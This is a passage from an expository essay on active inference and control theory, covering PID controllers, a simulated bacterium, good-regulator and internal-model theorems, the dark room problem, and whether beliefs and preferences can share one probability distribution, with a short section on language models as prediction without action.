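where a is the action and the πs are the precisions of the three sensed quantities. Adding up these changes over time produces the three responses of a PID controller. π₀ sets the response to the accumulated gap, π₁ to the present gap and π₂ to its rate of change. The equation for the cold room becomes the π₀ term when the prior variance is zero, so this controller is the extreme case of an agent that never revises its estimate.

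The model is mostly wrong. It assumes that the world returns to the target by itself, and that a single action changes a quantity, its rate of change and its acceleration by the same amount. Even so, a simplified controller without the derivative term kept a car at 10 km/h up a slope in Baltieri and Buckley's simulation. When a sudden wind disturbed the car, the controller soon brought it back to speed, although its model had no term for wind.

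The agent also learned its sensory precisions, which determined its control settings. Across 20 simulated cars with different initial settings, this learning reduced the total error after a disturbance to about the same low value. But it also made the controller respond more to sensor noise, so the car's speed fluctuated more.

*Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) reports a similar result for an agent that has to move a block to a target. The agent's estimates of the block's position and velocity were very inaccurate, but the block still reached the target. The agent's model included an imaginary spring and damper pulling the block into place, and the agent supplied the force that the spring would have exerted. *A tale of two densities* distinguishes more generally between an organism's generative model and the process that produces its observations,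 and argues that the model works as a control system.

These results show that regulation doesn't require an accurate model, but they don't show that every PID controller makes inferences. Baltieri and Buckley chose assumptions that lead to an equation engineers already had. According to *Predictive Coding* (2021), the derivation is useful because it makes the assumptions behind PID control explicit, so an engineer who knows more about a system can add that knowledge to the model.

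The controller also has to be right about which way its actions change the temperature. If someone connected it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it would respond to a cold room by cooling it further, and the growing gap would make it cool harder. The next section covers what else a controller must know.

Planning is more sensitive to simplifying assumptions than holding a quantity at a target is. Gottwald and Braun find that agents that treat their present and future states as independent can fail to reach a goal even in a simple grid. This assumption makes the calculations easier but ignores that an agent's current square limits where it can be next.

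### What a simulated bacterium learned

The PID controller's designers gave it a crude model. In *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) asked what model an agent would learn if it acted while learning. They simulated a bacterium looking for the source of a chemical. At each step it sensed whether the concentration rose or fell in the direction it faced, and either ran forward or tumbled, which turned it in a random direction.

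Its model had only two hidden states, a rising and a falling concentration, and it had to learn how running and tumbling changed them. The model contained no position, orientation or map. The bacterium preferred a rising concentration, and Tschantz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing actions during learning:

- **Expected free energy** combined the preference with a drive to learn about the effects of actions.
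- **Preference only** chose the actions that seemed most likely to lead to a rising concentration.
- **Information only** chose the actions that promised to reveal most about their effects.
- **Random** ignored both.

Each combination of training method and length produced 300 models. In each model's test, a bacterium started 400 units from the source and moved for 1,000 steps. All the bacteria used expected free energy during the test, so that any differences came from what they had learned.

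The bacteria trained with expected free energy learned to approach the source in the fewest steps, but their models were less accurate than those of bacteria that sought information or acted at random. Tschantz and colleagues measured accuracy as the KL divergence from a model with unlimited experience of every action in every state. Bacteria pursuing their preference spent most of their time running up the gradient, so they learned mainly about that. When the researchers reversed the preference, the bacteria learned mainly about running down the gradient instead.

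The models learned with expected free energy were also the simplest, in that they had the most parameters whose removal would improve the model evidence. The models learned from preference alone came second. All four groups started with the same possible states and transitions, so they were equally flexible, but they differed in their knowledge and in which parts of the world it covered.

The bacteria that followed preference alone had the least accurate models overall but were the best at predicting the results of the actions they chose themselves. Yet after 4,000 learning steps, 36 per cent of their models could not bring a bacterium even 50 units closer to the source, whereas every model from the other three groups could. In one failed model, the bacterium believed that tumbling was the best way to keep the concentration rising, so it tumbled constantly and never found out what running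 would do.

Tschantz and colleagues gave a similarly mistaken model to a simulated bacterium that used expected free energy. It tumbled for about 900 steps, until it had so little left to learn from tumbling that it began to run. It then learned that running kept the concentration rising, and continued to run. The drive to gain information had corrected the error that mattered, although other errors in the model remained.

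Tschantz and colleagues conclude that inaccuracies in their models helped produce good behaviour. The results support the weaker claim that a learner with limited time does well to concentrate on what its goals require. The random and information-seeking bacteria also learned to approach the source, though more slowly, and the mistaken beliefs about running trapped the others. The inaccuracy that Tschantz and colleagues consider useful is the bacterium's expectation of a rising concentration, which is its preference. They also designed the model without a map, so the simulation doesn't show that a bacterium able to learn a map would choose to do without one.

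Real bacteria may face no such choice. According to *Born to act*, signals from their receptors pass directly to the motors that move them, so they cannot make a prediction and wait to act on it. An agent needs a model of future consequences only when it can put off acting. Tschantz and colleagues likewise present their bacterium as a convenient test case, not a realistic account of the organism.

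### Prediction without action

A large language model is at the opposite extreme from the PID controller during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of existing documents. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) compares pretraining to perception, because each error changes the model and nothing the model produces changes the documents. In terms of the cold room, pretraining adjusts only the estimate and never the reading, because the model has no equivalent of a heater.

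They use the comparison to explain hallucinations, in which a model presents false statements as fact. A person's senses show the world from one place at one time. Pretraining is more like overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes between different years, speakers and contexts, some of them fictional. A system that has to predict such fragments must allow for many possible worlds, so we should expect it to make false statements about the real one.

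Deployment gives the model ways to act. Its answers appear on web pages, people carry out plans it has suggested, other software uses its output, and readers pick up its ideas. Kulveit and colleagues count these outputs as the active states of the model's Markov blanket. When they wrote in 2023, the model mostly lacked fast feedback from its actions. Its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, did not change in response to what it had done. New generations of models were trained about once a year and might encounter the effects in their training text.

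In the interview, Filan objects that the loop is already closed, because a language model adds each word it produces to the text it uses to predict the next. Kulveit partly agrees but compares this to short-term memory, since it doesn't change the weights. The added text can also mislead the model. Once a model has invented an expert, the invention becomes part of its input, and the model may treat it as evidence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to delusions of control, a psychiatric condition in which people attribute their own actions to an outside force.

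Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to close the longer loop in three ways, each tighter than the last. Model outputs could end up in the next model's training text, developers could train later versions on conversations with users, or a model could learn continuously from its own outputs and the replies. They predicted that a tighter loop would make models more aware of themselves. They imagined a person whose only view of the world is a feed from dozens of security cameras. That person could find themselves on the screens by looking for someone of the right appearance, but waving a hand would be quicker. On this view, action can add to an agent's knowledge as well as substitute for it.

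There is slight evidence for the loosest version of the loop. Kulveit tells Filan that models trained on internet text often identified themselves as ChatGPT, the assistant discussed most in that text. This suggests that models learn about themselves from what earlier models did, but it also shows that they can do this badly when they can't tell their own effects from another model's.

Kulveit and colleagues also predict that closing the loop would lead models to change the world to match their predictions, without anyone intending it. The equations for the cold room only partly support this, because a model would be driven to act only if its prior resisted revision. Kulveit concedes that pretraining provides no equivalent of an animal's fixed priors. Later training might provide one by fixing the model's beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan doubts that these beliefs are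 very deep, because people can remove a large model's safety training for less than a hundred dollars.

The push also depends on how action changes what the agent senses. Baltieri and Buckley's controller has this relation built in, whereas ordinary next-word training only adjusts a model to predict the text it is given, not to write things that will make future text easier to predict. Feeding a model's outputs into later training would let it influence its own data, but would not by itself train it to do so. Reinforcement learning does train a model on the results of its actions, but the reward determines which results it learns to produce, and a model rewarded for unpredictable results would learn to produce those.

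## How much a controller must know about what it controls

The simulated cruise controller held its speed with a model that was inaccurate in nearly every respect except the direction in which its actions changed the speed. In the 1950s, W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), had set a different minimum, on the number of responses a controller needs, with his law of requisite variety. Suppose a disturbance can take four forms, and each form leads to a different outcome under any one response. A controller with two responses can cut the number of outcomes to two, but no further. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, so a controller that must produce a single outcome needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

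The law counts responses, but a controller also has to match them to disturbances, and for that it needs to know something.

### A theorem that proves less than its title

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed to show that a controller needs a model of what it controls. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbances include the wind and the bird's angle of flight, the system is the bird and the gun, and the regulator is the hunter's brain. They call regulation successful if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible.

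Conant and Ashby's proof can be illustrated with a room that always starts in the same cold state. If a regulator heats it to 20°C on 70 per cent of days and to 18°C on the rest, the entropy of the outcome is 0.88 bits. If the regulator always chose the response that leads to 20°C, the entropy would be zero. Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers entropy, so an optimal regulator must get the same outcome every time the system is in the same state. If several responses lead to that outcome, the regulator can always use the same one without raising the entropy. The simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model.

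Conant and Ashby concluded that designers now had to make models, and that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment. But the model in their proof is only a fixed response to each state of the system, which is a very weak kind of model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the response could be the same for every state, as in a heater with a jammed switch. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the system's state perfectly, and Conant and Ashby concede that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is unnecessarily complex.

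A regulator can keep entropy low and still produce a bad result. A commenter on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of streets that tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tries to clear the garbage succeeds only sometimes, so the streets vary, while one that does nothing gets the same filthy streets every day and counts as "good". Others replied that "good" here only means keeping outcomes regular, and that one can restate a utility problem as an entropy problem.

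The theorem has kept its reputation despite these objections. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) disputes that the theorem has any bearing on consciousness but still takes it to establish that a regulator must contain a model.

### When a controller has to remember what it believes

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) first lets the regulator see only imperfect evidence and replaces low entropy with high expected utility as the goal. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves exactly like one that computes the posterior over the system's state and chooses its response from that alone. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this result to outcomes that are partly random. But a regulator can behave this way without computing a posterior.

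Wentworth adds a memory requirement so that the regulator has to contain a model. The regulator receives evidence in the morning and stores some of it, and in the evening new information determines what it has to do. Suppose the morning's evidence leaves a probability of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.9 that a room is warm. If the regulator will only have to decide whether to turn on the heating, and should do so whenever the room is probably cold, it can forget the difference between 0.1 and 0.3. But suppose someone may also offer it a ticket that pays a dollar if the room is warm. If the ticket costs 20 cents, the regulator should buy it when the probability is 0.3 and refuse when it is 0.1, so it has to remember which of the two probabilities the evidence gave.

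If any two posteriors call for different choices on some possible evening task, an optimal regulator's memory must distinguish all posteriors. If the regulator must also use as little memory as possible, it will store exactly the posterior, in some code, and won't record details such as which of two sets of evidence led to a posterior of 0.3.

This theorem does constrain a regulator's internal structure, but it doesn't apply to a thermostat, which acts on its current reading and remembers almost nothing. Another commenter doubts that any training data are varied enough to make every distinction matter, and expects a neural network to store whatever has mattered in its training so far. That seems the right way to apply the theorem to real systems. The theorem concerns knowledge of the system's present state, and an agent needs to keep only the knowledge its tasks might require.

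### What one bit of sensing buys

Some controllers can do well without any such knowledge. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove that

entropy removed ≤ most removable without sensing + information sensed

The information is the mutual information between the controller and the system's initial state. Sensing lowers the controller's average uncertainty about the system by that amount. The action it then chooses can remove no more uncertainty than the best action could without sensing. An observer who doesn't know which action the controller chose is at least as uncertain about the result as the controller.

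Suppose an object on a turntable is equally likely to face north, east, south or west, so its orientation has an entropy of two bits. The controller makes one move.

| Available moves | Bits sensed | Limit on bits removed | Bits it can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turns | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quarter turns | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quarter turns | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A strong magnet that pulls the object to north from anywhere | 0 | 2 | 2 |
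| A weak magnet that pulls it to north only from east, with or without a half turn first | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The same weak magnet | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Quarter turns only rearrange the four directions, so every bit of uncertainty removed has to come from sensing. A controller that senses whether the object faces north or east, rather than south or west, can make a half turn if it faces south or west, leaving two possible directions. Ashby's law describes this kind of case. The strong magnet removes both bits even though the controller has no information about the object, so a powerful enough actuator can substitute for knowledge of the present state.

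With the weak magnet, one bit of sensing raises the entropy removed from 0.5 to 2 bits. This gain of 1.5 bits is consistent with the limit because the term for acting without sensing is the most entropy that can be removed from *any* starting distribution, and the magnet would remove a whole bit from an object known to face north or east. Touchette and Lloyd explicitly define the term this way in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. The popular summary, that a bit of information adds at most one bit of control, can therefore fail for a particular starting distribution.

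Some systems are harder to control than the turntable. In a chaotic system, small differences grow at every step, so a controller has to keep sensing just to keep its uncertainty about the state from growing. If that uncertainty would otherwise double at each step, the controller needs at least one bit of information per step.

How well a controller regulates depends on how it uses its sensor's readings as well as on how accurate they are. If a room's temperature varies around 20°C with a variance of 4, and the thermometer's errors have a variance of 1, a reading carries 1.16 bits about the temperature. A controller that corrects for the whole gap between the reading and 20°C removes only one bit of the temperature's entropy, because it passes the thermometer's error on to the room. If it corrects for 0.8 of the gap, it removes all 1.16 bits. A Bayesian estimate would also give the reading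 a weight of 0.8, but the controller only has to multiply by a preset number. This is Wentworth's distinction between behaving as if one had a posterior and having one.

Touchette and Lloyd's limit concerns how definite the final state is, so a magnet at south would also remove two bits of uncertainty. To place the magnet at north, whoever mounted it had to know where north was.

### Generating the disturbance from inside

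In the room at 16°C, the heater whose power kept rising in response to the push reached 20°C. No gap is left at that point, but heat still leaks out. The heater can hold the temperature because it has stored the power level that cancels the leak.

This is integral control, the part of a PID controller that responds to the accumulated gap, and it is the simplest case of the internal model principle. The principle, as stated in Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, is that a system that regulates perfectly against a class of disturbances must contain a part that can generate every disturbance in the class. Integral control meets this requirement for constant disturbances because a stored number can generate any of them.

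An integral controller cannot generate a daily cycle on its own. Suppose that, without heating, the weather would move the room's temperature three degrees either side of its average every 24 hours. If the controller adjusts the heating each hour by enough to change the room's temperature by 0.8 degrees for each degree of error, the temperature still swings by about 0.9 degrees either side of 20°C. A faster response would reduce the swing but not eliminate it. To eliminate it, the controller needs a part that oscillates with a 24-hour period. Feedback then only has to set the size and timing of the oscillation.

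Sontag calls the internal model principle a "mold" for theorems, each with its own technical assumptions. For linear systems, *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) states that a controller that keeps the system stable also regulates it robustly if and only if it contains all the disturbance's dynamics that do not die away. Regulation is robust if it survives small changes in the system. Robustness, or a similar requirement, is needed because a system whose output is always zero regulates perfectly without containing a model of anything. Sontag instead requires the output to react briefly to sudden changes.

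The usual versions also assume that the controller senses only the error. Conant and Ashby describe a cow whose skin senses icy air, so its body makes more heat before its blood cools. A controller that senses the disturbance directly like this doesn't need a part that reproduces it, but if it estimates the heat loss wrongly, nothing corrects the mistake.

*Regulation without calibration* (2025) calls it unrealistic to require a controller to contain an exact copy of the disturbance, and asks how far engineers can relax that requirement. For example, an internal oscillator with a 23-hour period would not fully cancel a 24-hour cycle. Integral control has been so successful partly because it cancels constant disturbances, which have no period to get wrong.

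Baltieri (2023), in *The free energy principle and the internal model principle*, says that the internal model principle, unlike the good regulator theorem, "actually does what it says". Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that both results define "internal model" so loosely that the term covers systems that don't use one. The objection is fair for the integral controller, whose model is one number. It is weaker for the oscillator, because an engineer could hold the error signal at zero and see the heating still follow the daily cycle.

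### Agents that can reach many goals

The disturbance is only part of an environment, and an agent that plans may also need to know what its actions would do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from sensing and acting without internal representations. But Richens and colleagues prove that any agent that can reach enough different goals must have an internal model of its environment.

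Their environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities P for where each action leads. The agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can set such an agent goals and watch its actions can then estimate each P with an error of at most

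√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method is to offer the agent a choice and observe which option it takes. Suppose pressing a button warms a room with probability 0.7. An outsider who doesn't know this probability asks the agent either to start with action A and then get at most r successes in ten presses, or to start with action B and then get more than r. When r is 6, the probability of getting at most r successes is 0.35, so an optimal agent starts with B. When r is 7, the probability is 0.62, so it starts with A. From this switch, the outsider can infer that the button's probability of warming the room is near 0.7.

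If δ is 0.1 and P is 0.7, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of depth 101. Even an agent that guarantees only a tenth of the best success rate reveals P to within 0.065 if the depth is 1,001. For a rare event with a P of 0.001, however, the first agent's error could be nearly five times P, so it may know almost nothing about such events.

An agent with only one-step goals needs no model. To warm the room with its next button press, it has to know which button is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover any of the probabilities from such an agent's behaviour.

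One objection is that the goals in the proof amount to questions about P, so an agent that chooses well among them obviously has the answers. Richens and colleagues need only n such goals for each probability, not every possible goal. They also tested agents that didn't meet the proof's assumptions, using a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, but the models recovered from them were still accurate on average, and more accurate for agents that could handle deeper goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on perfect competence, though the test environment was small.

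According to the theorem, the model is in the agent's policy, which is what the agent would do in every situation for every goal. Such a policy could be an enormous table listing an action for each goal and history. Since the policy depends on the agent's internal workings, those workings must contain the model's information, but Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses it to plan.

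*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. Above that, an agent could flip a coin between the two options every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also finds simpler questions for estimating P when the agent does not randomise. If P is 0.7, an optimal agent prefers three successes in a row (0.343) to a single failure (0.3), but prefers a single failure to four successes in a row (0.240). These two choices place P between 0.68 and 0.72.

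Cifuentes's extension to agents that can't see the whole state is odder because the goals still concern the true states, so an agent can reach a goal without knowing it. In the proof, the agent mostly moves at random, and its only real decision comes at the start, when it chooses which option to pursue. If the goals concern only what the agent can observe, it need not know the underlying world, and Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result. Animals and robots usually face both conditions, so the extension applies to them less well than its title implies.

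*World Models in Pieces* (2026) describes a weaker requirement, under which an agent needs an accurate model only of the transitions that decide whether it succeeds. This fits the simulated bacterium, which did well even though it knew mainly what happened when it ran up the gradient.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracts models from agents that learn how valuable each action is for each goal. One agent was trained only to reach positions with a simulated robot arm, and a policy learned inside the model extracted from it was close to optimal on three tasks. Across networks of different sizes, better performance went with lower model error (rank correlation −0.98). Larger networks might be better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that a more accurate model improves performance.

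### Beliefs supplied by an observer

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) assume much less in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. An agent and its environment change in discrete steps without randomness, and an observer picks a "good set" of their joint states. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains some collection of joint states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then use this collection to derive a belief for each of the agent's internal states, namely the set of environment states that occur with that internal state in the collection.

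Suppose a thermostat controls a heater, and the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one when it is off. The thermostat switches off at 21°C, switches on at 19°C and otherwise stays as it is, so the temperature cycles between 19 and 21. While the heater is on, the temperature at the start of a step is 19 or 20, so the observer attributes the belief "19 or 20" to the "on" state and, by the same reasoning, "20 or 21" to the "off" state.

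These beliefs change consistently with the evidence. If the heater is on and the next reading is 21, someone reasoning from "19 or 20" would conclude that the room is at 21. The thermostat switches off, and its new belief, "20 or 21", is vaguer but still includes 21. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget detail in this way, as long as it never rules out a state that is still possible.

Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator has such an interpretation, with no further assumptions. But the interpretation can be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its belief never changes, however the door moves. A detective who rules out suspects one by one, by contrast, has beliefs that follow the evidence closely. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice to begin every design with a model, and they stress that another observer could attribute different goals and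 beliefs to the same system.

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, takes a middle position that also needs no probability distribution over the world. Ruffini calls a regulator good if the system's output is simpler to describe with regulation than without it, and proves that greater simplification more strongly favours pairs of world and regulator that share information. This is evidence that the regulator contains a model of the world, but it doesn't prove that any given regulator does.

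### The free energy principle beside these results

| Result | Main conditions | What follows about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Perfect sight of the system, lowest possible entropy, no needless complexity | One fixed response to each state |
| Wentworth | Optimal choices, costly memory, varied later tasks | The memory holds the posterior in some code |
| Internal model principle | Perfect regulation, plus robustness or a similar condition | A part of the controller can generate the disturbance |
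| Richens and colleagues | Near-optimal pursuit of many multi-step goals in a finite, visible world | The policy reveals what each action does |
| Virgo and colleagues | Successful regulation, no randomness | An observer can attribute consistent beliefs |
| Free energy principle, steady-state version | Steady distribution, Markov blanket, limits on circulation, a synchronisation map | The most likely internal state encodes a belief about the outside |

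Richens and colleagues reach the strongest conclusion about knowledge, because the recovered model has to match the real environment and predict the effects of actions the agent has not taken. The beliefs described by the free energy principle are about what the surroundings are doing, not what they would do if the agent acted differently. Active inference agents can predict the effects of different actions because their designers build in a model that does so. Richens and colleagues argue that their theorem justifies this design, since it replaces an assumption about what agents contain with one about what they can do, which is easier to measure. The theorem justifies giving such a model to an agent with many long-range goals, but not to a cell or a thermostat.

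Only Wentworth's theorem and the internal model principle require a particular kind of content inside the controller. The free energy principle is closer to the result of Virgo and colleagues, in which a belief is an interpretation of the internal states. They began partly by trying to remove the technical assumptions from Friston's 2019 monograph. They see a resemblance between beliefs in their result and the synchronisation map, but do not know whether the two are precisely related.

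The resemblance is closest if the good set contains every state in which the system still exists. They suggest this choice might formalise biologists' emphasis on self-maintenance. If their other conditions also hold, anything that continues to exist has a model of its surroundings, even without a steady distribution or a Markov blanket. This would include a stone, which would have the same kind of belief as the doorstop if it had only one internal state.

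## Whether beliefs and preferences can be one quantity

Decision theory describes a choice with two quantities, a probability for how likely each outcome is and a utility for how good it is. Active inference uses probabilities for both, so an agent that wants a warm room in some sense expects one. Critics object that an agent must be able to distinguish what it wants from what it thinks will happen.

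### The dark room

An agent that only avoided surprise would seem to do best by staying in the dark room mentioned earlier, yet people find such rooms unbearable. The prospect of starving doesn't obviously drive the agent out, because hunger is predictable. In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) quote the philosopher Colin Klein's remark that someone lying in the dark could predict perfectly that they would get hungrier and hungrier, and then die.

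Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*, debate the question as a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, answers that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on its sensations. Suppose a model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and divides the rest equally among eight everyday scenes. Each observation of darkness then has a surprisal of 4.61 nats, and each everyday scene only 2.09, so the agent leaves the dark, even though sensations there never vary and so have zero entropy, compared with 2.08 nats in the lit world. An animal that evolved in caves would stay. Friston admits that this is a tautology, and compares it to the one in natural selection, where the fit are those that survive.

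Thornton objects that this allows almost any behaviour. He imagines robots built to film football. They all minimise surprise but assign probabilities differently. One judges images by their overall statistics, finds a pink blob unremarkable and does nothing. Another expects texture everywhere and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. A third understands football, realises that the blob is an elephant on the pitch, and flees. Friston replies that evolution or a designer would select the robot with the lowest average free energy. On Thornton's description, that could well be the robot that does nothing, so selecting a good camera operator requires some other standard.

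Sun and Firestone accept that Friston's reply implies the agent would leave the dark room, but they doubt that it explains why anyone leaves. People may have no predictions about how long they linger in dark rooms, in which case the explanation is false. If theorists may add such predictions freely, the explanation is trivially true, because they could explain any behaviour by adding a suitable prediction. When the psychologist B. F. Skinner argued that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, Noam Chomsky similarly objected that "reinforcement", used this way, had no explanatory force.

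In reply, *Controlled Optimism* (2020), by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, argues that agents make optimistic predictions, such as expecting adequate blood sugar even in a famine, and then act to make them true. Sun and Firestone respond in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) that people would still leave a dark room even if a drip and a thermostat met their every bodily expectation. A theorist could add optimistic expectations about friends and hikes, but these count as optimistic only because the person wants them to come true, and an ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) regards the dark room objection as easy to dismiss, but also rejects this use of "optimism", since an agent that sought out dark rooms would then count as an optimist too.

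The other reply, *Curious Inferences* by Seth, Millidge and two colleagues, argues that minimising expected free energy makes agents curious, so they leave the dark room to learn about the world. Seth and colleagues say the drive to gain information arises naturally from the mathematics. But three of the four had argued that same year, in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, that the information term is there by construction. Curiosity also doesn't explain why people replay a favourite song. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain in detail why people read poetry or ride rollercoasters.

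The charge of triviality is fair when theorists add an expectation after seeing the behaviour. It is weaker when they have independent evidence for the expectation, such as a body temperature that physiologists can measure and use to predict what an animal will do in a new environment. Van de Cruys and colleagues claim that the theory makes specific predictions once theorists have defined the organism, its niche and its initial expectations. Decision theory is in much the same position, because theorists can also make it fit any single choice by adding a desire. The dark room therefore doesn't refute active inference, but it shows that avoiding surprise isn't enough to determine what an agent prefers. In *The utilitarian brain* (2024), Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues conclude that the free energy principle lacks an adequate notion of utility and is unlikely to unify brain science. They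 propose measuring the influence of information on behaviour separately from that of reward.

### Wishful thinking

If one probability represents both what an agent expects and what it wants, its desires distort its beliefs. Suppose the thermometer agent's room is warm only half the time. An agent with an accurate prior of 0.5 would lower its probability of warmth to 0.1 after a "low" reading. If the agent's prior is 0.8 because it likes warmth, the same reading lowers the probability only to 0.308, about three times the accurate value.

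Unwelcome predictions raise the opposite problem. Sun and Firestone describe someone who expects to drink too much on a night out. If predictions cause the actions that fulfil them, this one should make the person drink more, and friends who share the prediction should encourage the drinking. But people who expect this bring less cash or ask their friends to keep an eye on them.

Van de Cruys and colleagues use precision to decide whether a prediction works as a goal or as a belief. An agent acts to fulfil predictions it holds with high precision and revises the others. When a child who sees herself as a maths whiz finds that she isn't very good at maths, her prediction changes from something like a goal into something like a belief. In a hunger striker, social expectations temporarily have more precision than bodily ones. This doesn't explain the drinker, who may be quite certain of the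 prediction and still want it to fail. They also say that movement is set off by precise predictions about one's own body. That explains why people who expect a stock market crash don't go on to cause one, but it doesn't rule out the drinker's case, because lifting a glass is a bodily movement.

Models that plan with expected free energy avoid wishful thinking by keeping two distributions, a forecast and a set of preferences, which are very like a belief and a desire. Suppose the drinker's preferences give drunkenness a probability of 0.1, while their forecast is 0.9 with a full wallet and 0.3 with only the bus fare. The risk term, which measures how far the forecast is from the preferences, is 1.76 nats with the wallet and 0.15 without it, so the drinker leaves the wallet at home. The agent also doesn't have to distort its perception, because it can infer its current state from an accurate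 prior and consult its preferences only when it scores plans.

### One equation and two algorithms

Steven Byrnes would separate the algorithms as well as the quantities. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, he points out that when an agent predicts "high" and reads "low", it learns what it should have predicted. But if it opens a window and the room stays cold, it doesn't learn which other action would have worked. He concludes that prediction, a supervised learning problem, can't share an algorithm with choosing actions, a reinforcement learning problem. In the comments, he adds that people don't keep opening their wallets in the hope of finding a wad of cash. He thinks the brain largely avoids such wishful thinking because it updates its model of the world from sensory errors and not from reward.

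His argument works for an agent that has to discover good actions by trial and error, but it is too strong for one that already knows how its actions change its sensations. In the earlier cruise control simulation, the error in speed did determine which way the controller adjusted, because its designers had built in the direction of the effect. An agent can also learn the effects of its actions by prediction, as the simulated bacterium did with running and tumbling. But it still has to compare plans, which is a different computation from correcting a belief. Roman Leventov reasonably replies to Byrnes that researchers can study two coupled algorithms both separately and as a whole, but he still accepts that there are two algorithms.

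One of Friston's early simulations separated learning and action into two phases. In a comment on Scott Alexander's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* (2018), the researcher Eli Sennesh describes a simulated car that had to climb a hill. The car was first trained in an environment where it could only update its model, so it came to expect the route up. Friston then switched off the updating, which left action as the only way to remove the error. Sennesh calls this "downright cheating". The simulation certainly doesn't show a single process that determines when to learn and when to act.

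Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, acknowledges that many simulations specify preferences separately from the predictive model, but says this is "not a deep feature" of active inference, pointing to the derivation from precise agents, in which one model supplies both predictions and preferences. In that derivation, however, the agent prefers only what will probably happen. Giving an agent a goal it is unlikely to reach by habit requires a second distribution.

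Preferences and beliefs still share a format, since both are probability distributions and the score measures outcomes and information in the same units. Sennesh considers this one of the theory's best features, because the balance between exploring and pursuing a goal follows once the concentration of the preferences is set. But setting that concentration is also a way of choosing the balance. Bruineberg and colleagues observe that the minimum of free energy represents a good fit between an agent's beliefs and the world when there are no preferences, but also reflects what the agent values once preferences are included.

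### Reward as a log preference

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, turn any reward R over a finite set of states into preferences by setting

C(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Σ exp(βR(s′))

The sum runs over all states, and β sets how strongly the agent prefers better ones. If the agent can see the state of the world, its expected free energy for a plan is then

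G = −β × (expected reward) − (entropy of future states) + constant

Da Costa and colleagues prove that, as β grows without limit, the plan with the lowest G also has the highest expected reward. If several plans tie on reward, the agent picks the one with the most varied future states, as measured by entropy. The proof covers a finite number of steps and assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world and which states bring reward. If the agent can't see the state directly, its inference about the state must also be exact. With finitely many plans, the formula implies that a finite β is enough if it is large enough for differences in reward to outweigh differences in entropy.

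The best fixed plan doesn't always maximise reward. The standard planning loop scores fixed lists of actions, and in the food example an agent limited to such lists scored guessing above consulting the cue. Da Costa and colleagues find that the standard method maximises reward when it plans one step ahead, but not when it plans further. They find that the recursive method of *Sophisticated Inference* maximises reward over any finite number of steps, because it works backwards from the last decision. They add that the published version uses approximate inference, so its results in practice depend on how good the approximation is.

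### Matching and maximising

When β is not large enough, the agent tries to match how often each outcome occurs to its preferences instead of getting the best outcome. A commenter on Alexander's post objects that someone who values apples at 3 and oranges at 1 wants only apples, not apples three quarters of the time. The table gives the risk in nats of three plans, one that always yields an apple and two that sometimes yield an orange. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest risk.

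| Preference for apples | Apples always | Apples 95% of the time | Apples 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.144 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.041 | 0.596 |

With a preference of 0.99 for apples, the agent always takes apples, but only because no option gives it a 99 per cent chance of apples. If every mixture were available, it would accept some oranges unless its preference for apples were 1. Sennesh answers the commenter by asking why someone who wants only apples would pay anything for an orange. But a price shows what a person would give up for an orange, not how often they would like one instead of an apple.

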